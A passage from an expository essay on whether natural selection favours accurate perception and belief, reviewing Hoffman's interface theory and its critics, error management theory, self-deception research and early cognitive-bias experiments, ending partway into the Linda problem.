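Hoffman compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop. An icon lets someone open a file without knowing anything about the computer's circuits, and two files in the same folder may be stored in different places on the disk. Icons are useful partly because they hide these details. Hoffman's interface theory of perception holds that apples and tables are like icons, and that even space and time may belong to the display rather than to the world behind it. He has not softened the view: "My body is just an avatar in a VR game," he says in UCI School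 of Social Sciences' *You are an ‘avatar in a VR game,’ scientist claims* (2026).

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, use the example of a frog to explain the reasoning before arguing against it. Suppose the frog's eggs hatch only in moderately salty water, and the frog can distinguish four kinds of pool. If the four kinds run in order from fresh to salty, the frog can tell very fresh pools from very salty ones, but this doesn't help it because its eggs die in both. A second frog perceives these two kinds of pool as the same, which frees a category for telling good pools from excellent ones. The second frog perceives how good a pool is, not how salty it is, and it will leave more young.

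The second frog gains only because the payoff rises and then falls as the water gets saltier. If saltier water were always better, ranking pools by goodness would be the same as ranking them by saltiness. Hoffman's group thinks payoffs usually rise and then fall, since living things need most things in moderation. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, gives water as an example, since an animal with too little dies of thirst and one with too much drowns.

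### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash and colleagues, who include Hoffman, also prove a theorem that they take to show that the second frog's advantage is nearly universal. It has four ingredients:

- a set W of world states, such as the different amounts of food that a territory might hold, with a prior probability for each;
- a set X of sensory states, such as the few colours that an animal can see;
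- a perceptual map from W to X, which fixes the sensory state that each world state produces (or the chance of each sensory state, if the senses are noisy);
- a fitness function f, which gives every world state a payoff of zero or more.

The payoff depends on the animal as well as the world. For example, grass is worth more to a rabbit than to a lion, and more to a hungry rabbit than to a full one. The theorem treats the animal, its condition and its purpose as fixed.

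Two animals with the same senses then take turns to choose territories, and they differ only in how they choose. An animal with the "truth" strategy works out the single most probable world state behind each sensory state. It looks up what that world state would pay and picks the territory with the highest figure. An animal with the "fitness-only" strategy never settles on one world state. It averages the payoff over all the world states that could lie behind a sensory state x, weighting each by its probability:

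F(x) = Σ f(w) × P(w | x)

In the paper's own example, an animal chooses between foods. Suppose they are three kinds of fruit, each of which may look smooth or rough:

| Fruit | Share of all fruit | Chance of looking smooth | Chance of looking rough | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, a smooth fruit is most probably B (9 chances in 13) and a rough fruit is most probably C (3 in 5). So the truth animal treats smooth fruit as worth 4 and rough fruit as worth 3, and eats the smooth. The fitness-only animal takes the averages:

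F(smooth) = (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5

F(rough) = (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6

It eats the rough fruit and does better, because rough fruit is more often the rare and very nourishing A.

The general result is about dominance. Fitness-only dominates truth if it earns at least as much against either kind of opponent and earns more against at least one. In a very large population, a dominant strategy spreads until the other has disappeared. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the probability that fitness-only dominates is at least

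(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of sensory states. This is 1/3 for an animal with four sensory states, 3/5 for six and about 0.98 for a hundred.

The fitness-only animal picks the territory with the highest expected payoff by definition, so the truth animal's first choice can match it but never beat it. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only when both animals have the same favourite territory, and the paper gives the probability of this as 2/(|X| − 1). This calculation treats the two choices as independent. But the most probable world state also has the most weight in the expected payoff, so the choices will tend to agree. If each sensory state could come from only one world state, the two animals would always choose alike and fitness-only would have no advantage. The formula is therefore a fair guide only for animals whose sensory states could each come from many different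 world states.

A bigger problem is that the theorem shows that one rule for making decisions beats another, not that inaccurate senses beat accurate ones. The truth animal does badly in the example because it acts on its best guess and ignores everything else it knows. A sensible person, by contrast, takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%, even though she thinks it will probably stay dry. An animal that estimated the probabilities of A, B and C correctly and then considered what was at stake would choose the rough fruit, as the fitness-only animal does. Both animals have the same senses and need the same knowledge of which fruits are common and how they look.

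Hoffman's group would partly agree. They say they gave both animals probabilities for world states only to let them compete on equal terms, and they doubt that perception estimates the state of the objective world at all. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), makes the theorem conditional on the assumption that perception does estimate that state. But the theorem rules out only one, rather poor, way of using such estimates.

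*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), by the same group, examines how often a payoff function preserves the structure of the world and finds that it rarely does. If eleven amounts of a resource have eleven different payoffs, there are 39,916,800 ways to assign the payoffs to the amounts, and the payoffs rise or fall steadily with the amount in only two of them. The paper concludes that appeals to natural selection cannot support veridical perception without new and very restrictive assumptions about payoffs. However, this count gives equal weight to payoffs that jump about at random, such as 50 grams of salt being ideal, 51 deadly and 52 ideal again. Real payoffs mostly change gradually. They still need not rise steadily, as the frog's case shows, but a count of all possible functions is weak evidence about the ones animals face.

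### One pair of eyes for two tasks

Hoffman and his colleagues also ran simulations in which the perceptual map itself evolves, and these bear more directly on whether accurate senses survive. In one model, the world has eleven amounts of a resource, numbered 1 to 11, and the animal sees only two colours. Typical payoffs for the eleven amounts, in order, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The important feature of the animal's perceptual map is which amounts share a colour.

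One possible map gives resource amounts from 4 to 8 one colour and all other amounts a second colour. An animal that always picks the first colour earns 17.6 on average. Another map gives low amounts (1 to 6) one colour and high amounts (7 to 11) the other. An animal with this map does best by picking the colour for low amounts, but it earns only 11 on average. Only the second map preserves the order of the amounts, so the veridical animal earns less on this task, as Hoffman says it will.

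Suppose the animal also has to use the same map for a second task, which yields 20 for resources 7 to 11 and nothing otherwise.

| | 4 to 8 share a colour | Low split from high |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 17.6 | 11 |
| Second task | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 27.6 | 31 |

The order-preserving map now wins. The second task is only an illustration, chosen because it conflicts with the first, and the totals assume that the better colour is always on offer. On that assumption, a map that gave resource 7 its own colour would do better still, with 39, though an animal would seldom find that one resource. If the animal instead meets two randomly drawn resources at a time, the order-preserving map still beats the map that groups 4 to 8, by 25.2 to 23.5, and the map that singles out resource 7 falls to 21.2. A map that differs from the order-preserving one only in the colour of resource 1 does slightly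 better, with 25.3, so two tasks can push perception most of the way towards the true order without making it perfect.

Prakash and colleagues, from Hoffman's group, anticipated the objection that an animal's needs change. They answer that both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment, so their theorem still applies. This is true of the two strategies they define. But when a fitness-only animal goes from hungry to thirsty, it has to work out a new average fitness for every sensory state, which it can do only because it still has probabilities for the underlying states of the world. The theorem also takes the perceptual map as given, so it cannot show which map would evolve in an animal with several needs.

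The vision scientist Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that perceiving only payoffs may fail an animal even when it has just one need. As Dalla Riva (2026) summarises his point in *Between Interface and Truth*, such an animal can tell that its salt level is wrong but not whether to look for salt or for fresh water. Anderson accepts that payoffs usually rise and then fall as amounts increase, but he concludes, contrary to Hoffman, that this is why an animal needs perception that keeps amounts in order. If an interface theorist gave the animal different sensations for "too little" and "too much", it would perceive low, right and high amounts as three different things, which would make its perception much more accurate.

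Martínez (2019) added another objection, which *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) cites as concerning information that is useful only when an animal combines several signals. In one example, red berries are safe in summer and poisonous in autumn, and green berries are the reverse. If the colours and seasons are equally common, neither colour nor season alone indicates whether a berry is safe. Eyes tuned only to payoffs would therefore treat all berries alike. An animal that sees the colour and also senses the season can work out what to eat, so selection would favour eyes that register colour, even though colour has no fixed value of its own. This argument relies on an assumption about payoffs, as *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* demands, but the assumption is hardly restrictive, because the value of most things depends on the circumstances.

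### Simulations with many tasks

Berke and colleagues tested the effect of several tasks directly. They kept the eleven resources and two colours of the earlier simulations. Each run started with 1,000 artificial animals with random colour maps. Only about 1% of possible maps preserve order, so nearly all the first animals had inaccurate perception.

In each generation, every animal made 100 choices, each among two to eleven resources. It always knew which task it was doing, used that task's payoffs to calculate which colour was better on average, and took a resource of that colour. Its map from resources to colours stayed the same across tasks. Animals then had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the eleven entries in a young animal's map had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching colour. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations, and there were 1,000 simulations for each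 number of tasks.

| Number of possible tasks | Runs in which a veridical map was the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | a majority |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one task, the simulations largely reproduce Hoffman's result. Most of the 8% arose because the best payoffs happened to lie near one end of the scale, so separating good from bad also separated high from low. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of all the animals in the final generation divided the scale at its midpoint. Another 11% had maps that differed from an order-preserving map by a single resource at the end of the scale, much like the near miss in the two-task example.

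Two tasks can be enough for selection to favor accurate perception, if they are different enough. The hundreds of tasks in the earlier simulations were drawn at random, and many were nearly the same. In further simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied how far their payoff curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, 90% of runs ended with an inaccurate map. When they overlapped by about half, 91% ended with an accurate one, and when they overlapped by only about a tenth, all of them did. Berke and colleagues give the example of a stick, which someone might want as firewood or as a weapon. A wet, heavy branch is bad firewood but a good weapon, and a person who saw only "good stick" or "bad stick" could not tell which use it suited.

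Hoffman could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the stick looks different when the animal's need changes. The simulations rule this out by assumption, since each animal keeps one map for life. Berke and colleagues defend the assumption with evidence that goals and knowledge have little influence on what people see, such as the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion. In some experiments, people wearing heavy backpacks seemed to see hills as steeper, but the effect vanished when the experimenters gave them another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that they had been guessing what answer was wanted. Psychologists still argue about how much goals and knowledge affect perception, and Berke and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on perception not changing with need.

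They also think the interface theory may be right about simpler animals. A dung beetle perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung and so doesn't need to see the ball as it really is. Human vision is at the other extreme, because people use it for nearly everything they do. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) reaches a similar view through a different argument. It distinguishes tasks for which a mental shortcut is enough from tasks that need an accurate internal model, and argues that visual perception needs an accurate model.

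A changing environment may matter as well as a variety of needs. If the climate shifts so that the frog's eggs do best in saltier water, a frog that perceives saltiness needs only a new preference, while a frog that perceives only how good the water would have been for its eggs before the shift needs new senses. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues considered environmental change in 2021. So did Mattes in *The case against The case against reality* (2026), a *Biological Theory* article whose title refers to Hoffman's book *The Case Against Reality*. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, Mattes used the code and data published by Berke's group. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, by Angelucci and colleagues, describes a model in which perception that is at least partly accurate generally does better. This can hold even when an animal that detects apparently useless information uses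 no more bits than one that ignores it.

### Which distinctions does selection keep?

Simulations cover only the cases that somebody ran. In 2012, Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh asked whether perception that serves many fitness functions would become more veridical. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open until somebody worked out the mathematics. Dalla Riva has now worked it out for animals that use one fixed map for all their tasks.

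He measures how well a map serves an animal by how accurately it could estimate the value of things from its percepts alone. For any two world states, let σ² be the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over the animal's tasks. If π(w) is the probability of a world state, the average squared error of a map is

R = ½ Σₓ (1/π(Cₓ)) Σ π(w₁) π(w₂) σ²(w₁, w₂)

where Cₓ is the group of world states that produce percept x, and the inner sum covers every pair of states within the group. The formula looks complicated, but it has a simple consequence. A map loses accuracy only by merging states, and it loses something whenever it merges two states that differ in value for some task the animal actually faces. Merging states that are worth the same on every task costs nothing.

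On the first task, resources 1 and 11 both have a payoff of 0, resources 2 and 10 both have a payoff of 2, and so on, so an animal with only that task can merge five pairs of the eleven resources and needs six percepts. On the second task, resource 1 has a payoff of 0 and resource 11 has a payoff of 20. For an animal that does both tasks equally often, σ² for this pair is (0² + 20²)/2 = 200, and merging them adds about 9.1 to the average squared error if all eleven resources are equally common. No two resources have the same payoffs on both tasks, so this animal needs eleven percepts to avoid adding any error.

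Dalla Riva calls a map "ecologically veridical" if it keeps every distinction that the animal's tasks require. He proves that such maps have the lowest error, and that selection leads a population to the best map that mutations can reach. When an animal has too few percepts to keep every useful distinction, the best map keeps the ones that matter most, given how common the states are. He expects a bird of prey, for instance, to distinguish movements finely but the textures of still objects poorly. Adding tasks can only increase the number of distinctions worth keeping. In this account, Hoffman's theorem is the case of an animal with one task.

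Dalla Riva's theorem vindicates perception less fully than Berke's simulations seem to. In the simulations, a veridical map preserves the order of amounts. In the theorem, percepts are arbitrary labels and it matters only whether different states get different labels, so eleven unrelated smells would work as well as eleven shades from pale to dark. Hoffman could therefore accept the theorem and say that a good desktop also has a separate icon for every file that matters. The theorem makes it hard to argue that natural selection hides useful facts from us, but it leaves open whether our percepts resemble what they stand for.

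In a preprint from November 2026, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues studied a much smaller world by listing every possibility in it. The world has four equally likely states, each combining two yes-or-no facts, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous and whether it is large. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, and the researchers worked out the best score each grouping allows on three tasks.

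Suppose two animals need to tell which mushrooms are poisonous. The first separates poisonous mushrooms from harmless ones and ignores size. It has one bit of information about each mushroom and can be right every time. The second tells large mushrooms from small ones, but can tell which are poisonous only among the large ones. It has more information, an average of 1.5 bits per mushroom, but is right at most 75% of the time because it has to guess whether the small ones are poisonous.

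This doesn't support Hoffman, because removing information didn't help the first animal. In 135 comparisons between a grouping and a finer version that kept all its distinctions and added more, the finer version allowed a higher score in 90 and the same score in 45. It never did worse, because an animal can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need. In the eleven-resource example, both maps have two colours. The map that groups 4 to 8 wins the first task because its one distinction suits that task, and an animal with eleven colours could match it on any task. An animal with less information can do better only if the other animal has the wrong information or if extra information has a drawback.

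### Does the theory define accuracy fairly?

Some critics think Hoffman goes wrong before he reaches the models. Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that Hoffman's case depends on serious misunderstandings. In a reply printed in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman lists three charges against him: that he misunderstands representation, that he is really arguing for veridical perception *of fitness*, and that nobody can judge whether a perception is true before saying what it is a perception of.

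On the first charge, Hoffman objects that Cohen attributes to him an absurd theory, that a percept is truthful only if it is identical to the thing it represents. His group's definition is more reasonable, since it requires only that perception preserve the structure of the part of the world it covers. The other two charges are harder to answer. The pools that the second frog sees as green are good for its eggs, so if green means "good for my eggs", the frog is right. Hoffman's group stresses that fitness depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, so a perception of fitness does not describe the world as it is apart from the animal. That is true, but "this water would kill your eggs" is still a fact. On this reading, the models would show that some animals perceive facts about how things affect them instead of facts about the things alone, which is much less alarming than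 the conclusion that perception hides the truth.

The psychologist Hummel, in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, objects that the simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because they treat what an animal sees and what it does as the same thing. People can see that two glasses contain different amounts without wanting either. He also thinks that nobody in the field holds the versions of veridical perception that Hoffman refutes. The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* replies that Hoffman's group classified every possible definition of veridical perception, and that none could compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. That list may well be complete, but each contest used only one payoff function, and veridical maps mostly won when Berke and colleagues used more than one.

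The theory may also refute itself, much as Plantinga says naturalism does. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils and finches. If perception doesn't show us the world, it is unclear why anyone should believe in the selection from which Hoffman derives this. In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Hoffman and Prakash answer that there is no contradiction. They assume that perception evolved, conclude that it is about fitness, and treat this as a hypothesis with testable predictions, one of which is that physical objects have no causal powers. They add that if perception did not evolve, science has no other explanation for it.

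They are right that the theory isn't a paradox, because a person can assume something and work out mathematically what follows. But that establishes only what would be true if evolution happened as biologists describe, in a world of organisms that compete for real resources. Someone who concludes that organisms and resources are icons has given up part of that description and needs another reason to think that selection still operates behind the icons.

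### From seeing quantities to holding beliefs

In all these models, an animal senses the amount of something and makes a choice. Even the most accurate animals in Berke's simulations can tell only whether a resource is in the lower or upper half of its range, which is very little knowledge. Berke and colleagues conclude that humans see the world "as it is, after all", which goes well beyond a result about eleven amounts and two colours. They argue that their result should extend to richer kinds of perception as long as an animal has many more tasks than dimensions along which it can perceive. That seems plausible, but they did not simulate it. The models also assume that there are real amounts in a real order, so they cannot test Hoffman's more radical suggestion that space and time are part of the interface.

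Abstract beliefs are even further from what these models cover. The simulated animals form no beliefs about whether a stranger is lying, how old the universe is or whether Smith knows who will get the job. Dalla Riva's theorem gives some reason to trust perceptions that guide many different actions, but it also implies that selection can let a distinction disappear if it never affects fitness, and many distinctions in science and philosophy probably never do. Hoffman's results do not count against abstract thought either, and he has to rely on it to prove a theorem. Economists who misjudge a man's chance of dying of prostate cancer are usually not making an error of perception.

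## Cost models: when selection favours error

Someone who hears a rustle in the grass can make two mistakes. She can jump away from nothing, which wastes a moment and a little energy, or ignore a snake, which may kill her. In *Error Management Theory*, the psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) argue that differences like this have shaped the human mind. If one kind of mistake did our ancestors more harm than the other over many generations, selection should have left people prone to the less harmful one, even if they make more mistakes overall.

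### How cautious should an animal be?

Let p be the probability that there is a snake, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Jumping wastes F whenever there is no snake, so it costs (1 − p) × F on average. Staying put costs p × M on average. Jumping is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means whenever p is above

p* = F / (F + M)

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Best to react above | False alarms per real danger at that point |
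|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |

Even a modest difference in harm between the two errors lowers the threshold considerably. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 41 percentage points lower than if they were equally harmful. Another factor of ten lowers it by only 8 more.

Suppose that a miss reduces fitness by 100 units and a false alarm reduces it by 1. A woman hears 1,000 rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a snake. If she jumps every time, she has 980 false alarms and loses 980 units. If she never jumps, she makes only 20 mistakes but loses 2,000 units. Selection therefore favours jumping every time, even though she is wrong 98% of the time.

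The theory doesn't always predict too many alarms. Haselton and Nettle's *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006) gives an example in which sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If snakes are nearly harmless, it is best to assume a doubtful object is a stick. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is best to assume the object is a snake, even when its appearance is five times as typical of sticks as of snakes. Nobody has measured how much such mistakes harmed our ancestors, so in practice the theory can predict the direction of a bias but not its size.

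### Approaching sounds

People tend to think that an approaching object will reach them sooner than it does. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* describes a 1990 experiment in which people watched a car approach until it disappeared, then pressed a button when they thought it would have arrived. They pressed it early, by 20% to 40% of the true time. Responding early to an approaching object is usually safer than responding late, so the theory predicts this sort of error.

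In Neuhoff's *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds* (2016), eighty people listened through headphones to a simulated object passing at about 34, 45 or 56 miles an hour. On average, they judged its speed to be 39 when it was approaching and 32 when it was moving away. The difference was larger for close sounds (effect size 0.47) than for distant ones (0.15), which fits the theory, since close objects are more dangerous. Another 200 people, who each heard only one direction, gave averages of 36 and 28. However, the true average was 45, so listeners underestimated the speed in both directions, and were more accurate about approaching sounds. The experiments show that people judge approaching sounds to be faster than receding ones, but not that they overestimate the speed of approaching sounds.

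A more direct test went against the theory. In *No error on the side of safety*, Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026) played students a tone that either grew louder, as if approaching, or grew quieter. A quarter of a second later, they played a second tone and asked whether it was as loud as the end of the first. If hearing has a built-in safety margin, people should remember a rising tone as ending louder than it did. The 30 students showed no such tendency and, if anything, remembered the end as quieter. A second experiment, with 32 students, added steady tones to correct for general errors in judging loudness. After this correction, the shift in remembered loudness for rising tones was close to zero.

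These results concern loudness, not arrival time, so they don't explain away the early button presses. But Merz and colleagues point out that one of Neuhoff's experiments, from 2001, had no steady sounds for comparison. Its listeners judged both approaching and receding sounds to be about 5 metres away when the sounds were 20 metres away, so part of the apparent safety margin may be a general tendency to hear things as too close.

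### Misreading other people's interest

Haselton and Buss applied their theory to courtship. They supposed that an ancestral man lost more by missing a willing partner than by pursuing an unwilling one, so they predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest. An ancestral woman who wrongly trusted a man's promises risked raising a child alone, so they predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment.

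In the first study, 217 students rated how far men avoid commitment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Women gave an average of 4.52 and men 3.96. In the second, 289 students imagined having been on a few dates with someone and judged what 15 acts, such as holding hands, would show about that person's intentions. They also said what they themselves would intend by the same acts. On a scale from −3 to +3, men put women's interest in sex at 1.02, while women put their own at 0.13. Women put men's interest in a committed relationship at 1.21, while men put their own at 1.65.

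The conclusion that men overestimate women's sexual interest depends on the women's answers being correct, which is hard to check. On another set of questions, men rated women's sexual interest at 0.12, women rated other women's at −0.34, and women rated their own at −1.69. Either of the women's ratings could be used as the standard for the truth, but they differ by 1.35, while men's and women's ratings of women in general differ by only 0.46. Haselton and Buss expected women to understate their own interest and perhaps exaggerate their rivals', so they looked for cases in which men's ratings were higher than both. Men's ratings were higher, but both standards still come from questionnaires.

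The theory also predicts that men will not overestimate their sisters' interest in sex, because there is no sexual opportunity to miss. Men rated their sisters much lower than other women, at −1.03 against 0.02. But women rated their brothers lower than other men by an even larger margin, −0.50 against 1.37, which nobody had predicted. Perhaps people of both sexes prefer not to think of their siblings sexually.

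Another explanation is that people assume others feel as they do. *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, a thesis that tested both explanations, found that people's own interest strongly predicted how they misread the other person's interest. In its second study, men overestimated romantic interest and women underestimated it, but only in one type of pair.

Fox (2024) argues in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* that people learn such biases from experience instead of inheriting them. Women past menopause do not show the doubt about men's commitment, and neither do women who especially want a committed relationship. The first finding is weak evidence for learning, because an inherited bias could also depend on whether a woman can become pregnant.

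### Caution does not require a false belief

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". The woman who jumps at a 2% chance of a snake therefore believes, in their sense, that there is a snake, though in the ordinary sense she may correctly believe that it is almost certainly a stick.

McKay and Efferson's main objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010) is that although unequal costs are a good reason for cautious action, someone with accurate beliefs can be just as cautious by using the same threshold. The same applies to bold action. A gambler who accepts a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1 makes a good bet, even if he knows he will probably lose.

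Exaggerating the danger on top of setting a low threshold for jumping can do harm. Suppose the chance of a snake is really 0.2%, but the woman believes it is 2%. If a needless jump costs 1 and a bite costs 100, she will jump at all 1,000 rustles, at a cost of 998, to avoid two bites that would have cost 200. She has allowed for the cost of a bite twice, once in her threshold and once in her belief. The false belief can also mislead her when she has another goal, such as finding firewood. In simulations by Berke and colleagues, perception tuned to one task similarly failed at another.

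*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment that tried to separate the two effects with 670 people in Zurich. A die roll set a hidden colour, which was red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3. Each person got a private clue that was right 60% of the time, then guessed the colour for money. Someone with a red clue and no other information should put the chance of red at 43%. If both mistakes cost 6 francs, she should guess blue, because red is less likely. If wrongly guessing blue costs 12 francs and wrongly guessing red still costs 6, she should guess red whenever its chance is above 1/3, so her best guess changes to red even though her belief stays the same.

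People did guess red far more often when the costs were unequal. The researchers also looked for a supposed inherited tendency to suspect that someone unseen is behind events. For some groups, they described the payments in the red state as rewards and punishments ("We will punish you") rather than as rising or falling income. The wording had no detectable effect on guesses. This is only modest evidence against such a tendency, because a few words on a screen may be too weak to trigger it. But the experiment does show how much costs can change behaviour without distorting beliefs.

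### When could selection distort the belief itself?

McKay and Efferson argue that selection would favour distorted beliefs only if something prevented accurate ones, such as the energy a brain would need to form them. If estimates of when an approaching object will arrive are bound to be somewhat wrong, early estimates are better than late ones. But an accurate estimate and a habit of moving in good time would be better still.

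A limit on action could have a similar effect. An animal that can flee only when a predator seems more likely than not cannot lower its threshold to 1%, so it will flee from small risks only if they seem large. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) defend error management theory along these lines, suggesting that a brain may need less energy or time to produce a biased belief than to weigh consequences carefully. A biased belief may also be easier to evolve from the brain an animal already has. Selection keeps small improvements as they arise, so a population can get stuck with a fairly good solution if every route to a better one passes through something worse.

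These limits are plausible, but showing that accurate thinking takes effort isn't enough to explain a particular bias. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* describes a model of a brain that saves effort by making its estimates less precise, which moves its estimates of a coin's chance of landing heads towards 50%. A brain like that would overestimate a 1% danger, as error management theory requires, but it would also underestimate a 99% danger, which is the more harmful mistake. To explain the bias, error management theory needs a limit that pushes belief in the safe direction.

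### False beliefs that might help

Some false beliefs might be useful in themselves, regardless of how harmful different mistakes are. In 2009, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed the candidates and, according to Johnson and colleagues, concluded that true beliefs are usually best for an organism but that "positive illusions" are sometimes better. These are overly positive beliefs about one's own qualities, control over events and future. They might help by making people more ambitious and persistent.

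Some evidence suggests that people favour good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reanalysed earlier data and found that people came closer to revising their beliefs as probability theory requires after good news than after bad. Critics had found the reverse for pleasant events, such as an unexpected success, but the paper attributes this to faults in their method. Even if the bias is real, it could be harmful or make no difference to fitness.

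McKay and Efferson's objection applies to some of these illusions too. A singer who knows she has a 5% chance of winning a competition may still enter if the prize is large enough, so she doesn't need to think her chance is 50%. An illusion is more plausibly useful if it improves her odds, for example if believing that she will win steadies her voice.

In a 2011 model by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, overconfidence spreads when animals are unsure of their rivals' strength and the prize is large compared with the losses from fighting. An overconfident animal claims food that a more realistic one would give up. But a realistic animal could also claim it because the food is worth the risk. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues judge such explanations "still lacking in crucial regards" and ask for a clearer distinction between biased thinking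 and biased outcomes.

*Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) describes a simulation in which false beliefs evolve. Each of its 500 agents had three neighbours and could give a neighbour a benefit at a smaller cost to itself. Agents chose whatever seemed best for themselves, based on inherited and possibly mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, but the true payoffs determined who reproduced. When the benefit was about 4.3 times the cost, most agents evolved the false belief that cooperating was in their own interest. When it was 2.1 times the cost, most had roughly accurate beliefs about the payoffs. Cooperation could spread at the higher benefit because offspring settled beside their parents, so cooperators often had cooperators for neighbours. But these agents had almost no way to come to cooperate except through a false belief about the payoffs. Real animals can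 also care about their neighbours, and so help them without being mistaken about who benefits.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that selection might favour people who deceive themselves before deceiving others. Someone who knows he is lying may give himself away by hesitating or looking nervous, but he has nothing to hide if he believes what he says. The objection about caution does not apply here, because the harm comes from knowing the truth.

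The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in two experiments with 688 people, published in 2019 as *Deception and self-deception*. After a difficult test, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before speaking to anyone, those participants privately overestimated their performance more than the other half did. The researchers also gave people partly random feedback, and those whose confidence it raised by chance were more persuasive afterwards.

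This is good evidence for both halves of Trivers's idea, that people talk themselves into things they want others to believe and that doing so makes them more persuasive. But it comes from a short conversation about a test score, and selection depends on what happens over a lifetime. Someone who overrates himself may win a job and then fail at it, and people who know him well may learn to discount what he says.

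### Mismatch: good rules in the wrong place

A rule of judgement that served people well in ancestral conditions can also fail in modern ones, which psychologists call evolutionary mismatch. Fixed distortions of belief would be especially prone to it, because someone who inherits an exaggerated idea of a danger will keep it after the danger has gone, whereas accurate judges of risk can adjust when the consequences of error change.

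One proposed example is the "hot hand", the expectation that successes come in streaks. Fruit often grows in clumps, so a person who has just found some has reason to expect more nearby. Coin tosses have no such pattern. In 2009 Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett asked people to search for various things on a computer and predict after each attempt whether the next would succeed. The results were as random as coin tosses, but people kept expecting streaks. They did so even when searching for birds' nests, which are spread out in nature. If the habit is inherited, it therefore seems to be a general one that people don't adjust to what they are looking for.

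McKay and Efferson point out that the wrong guesses in this experiment cost nothing. Any way of guessing would have been right half the time, so someone who knew the results were random could also have guessed streaks. They suggest tossing two coins in turn, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails. If each coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time, a person who always predicts a repeat will be right only 32% of the time, compared with 68% for one who always predicts a change. Anyone who kept betting on streaks would lose money because of a false belief.

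Mismatch is easy to propose after an error has been found. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* notes that it is hard to predict when a problem differs enough from its original setting to cause errors. Researchers can make the idea testable by describing the original setting, checking that description where possible (by mapping where fruit grows, for instance), and predicting before testing where people will do well and where they will fail. Even then, people who do well with clumped fruit may have learned the rule by picking fruit rather than inherited it. An inherited bias may need no experience, so *Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation* compares newborns with young adults listening to approaching sounds.

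The ancestral setting is uncertain. *Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011) criticises the idea that the mind is a set of adaptations to the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago. Many human genes have changed under selection more recently, and people have altered the conditions in which they develop and evolve. To explain an error as a mismatch between a Stone Age hunter's rule and modern life, we therefore also need some reason to think that neither later selection nor a modern childhood has corrected the rule.

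## Laboratory experiments that found systematic errors

An explanation of why selection might favour an error is of little use unless people make that error. From about 1970, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for errors directly, using a method that soon became standard. The experimenter writes a short problem with a known right answer, gives it to many people, and checks whether most go wrong in the same direction. The direction matters because scattered mistakes may only reflect ignorance. For example, if a hundred people guess the weight of a cow and half guess too high, they may just know little about cows, but if ninety guess too high, something is pushing their guesses up.

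The standard for a correct answer depends on the problem. Some problems, such as estimating the length of a river, have a factual answer. Others test whether answers are consistent with a rule of probability. In others, no single answer is right, but two groups given the same choice in different words should choose alike on average.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which statement was more probable:

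- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

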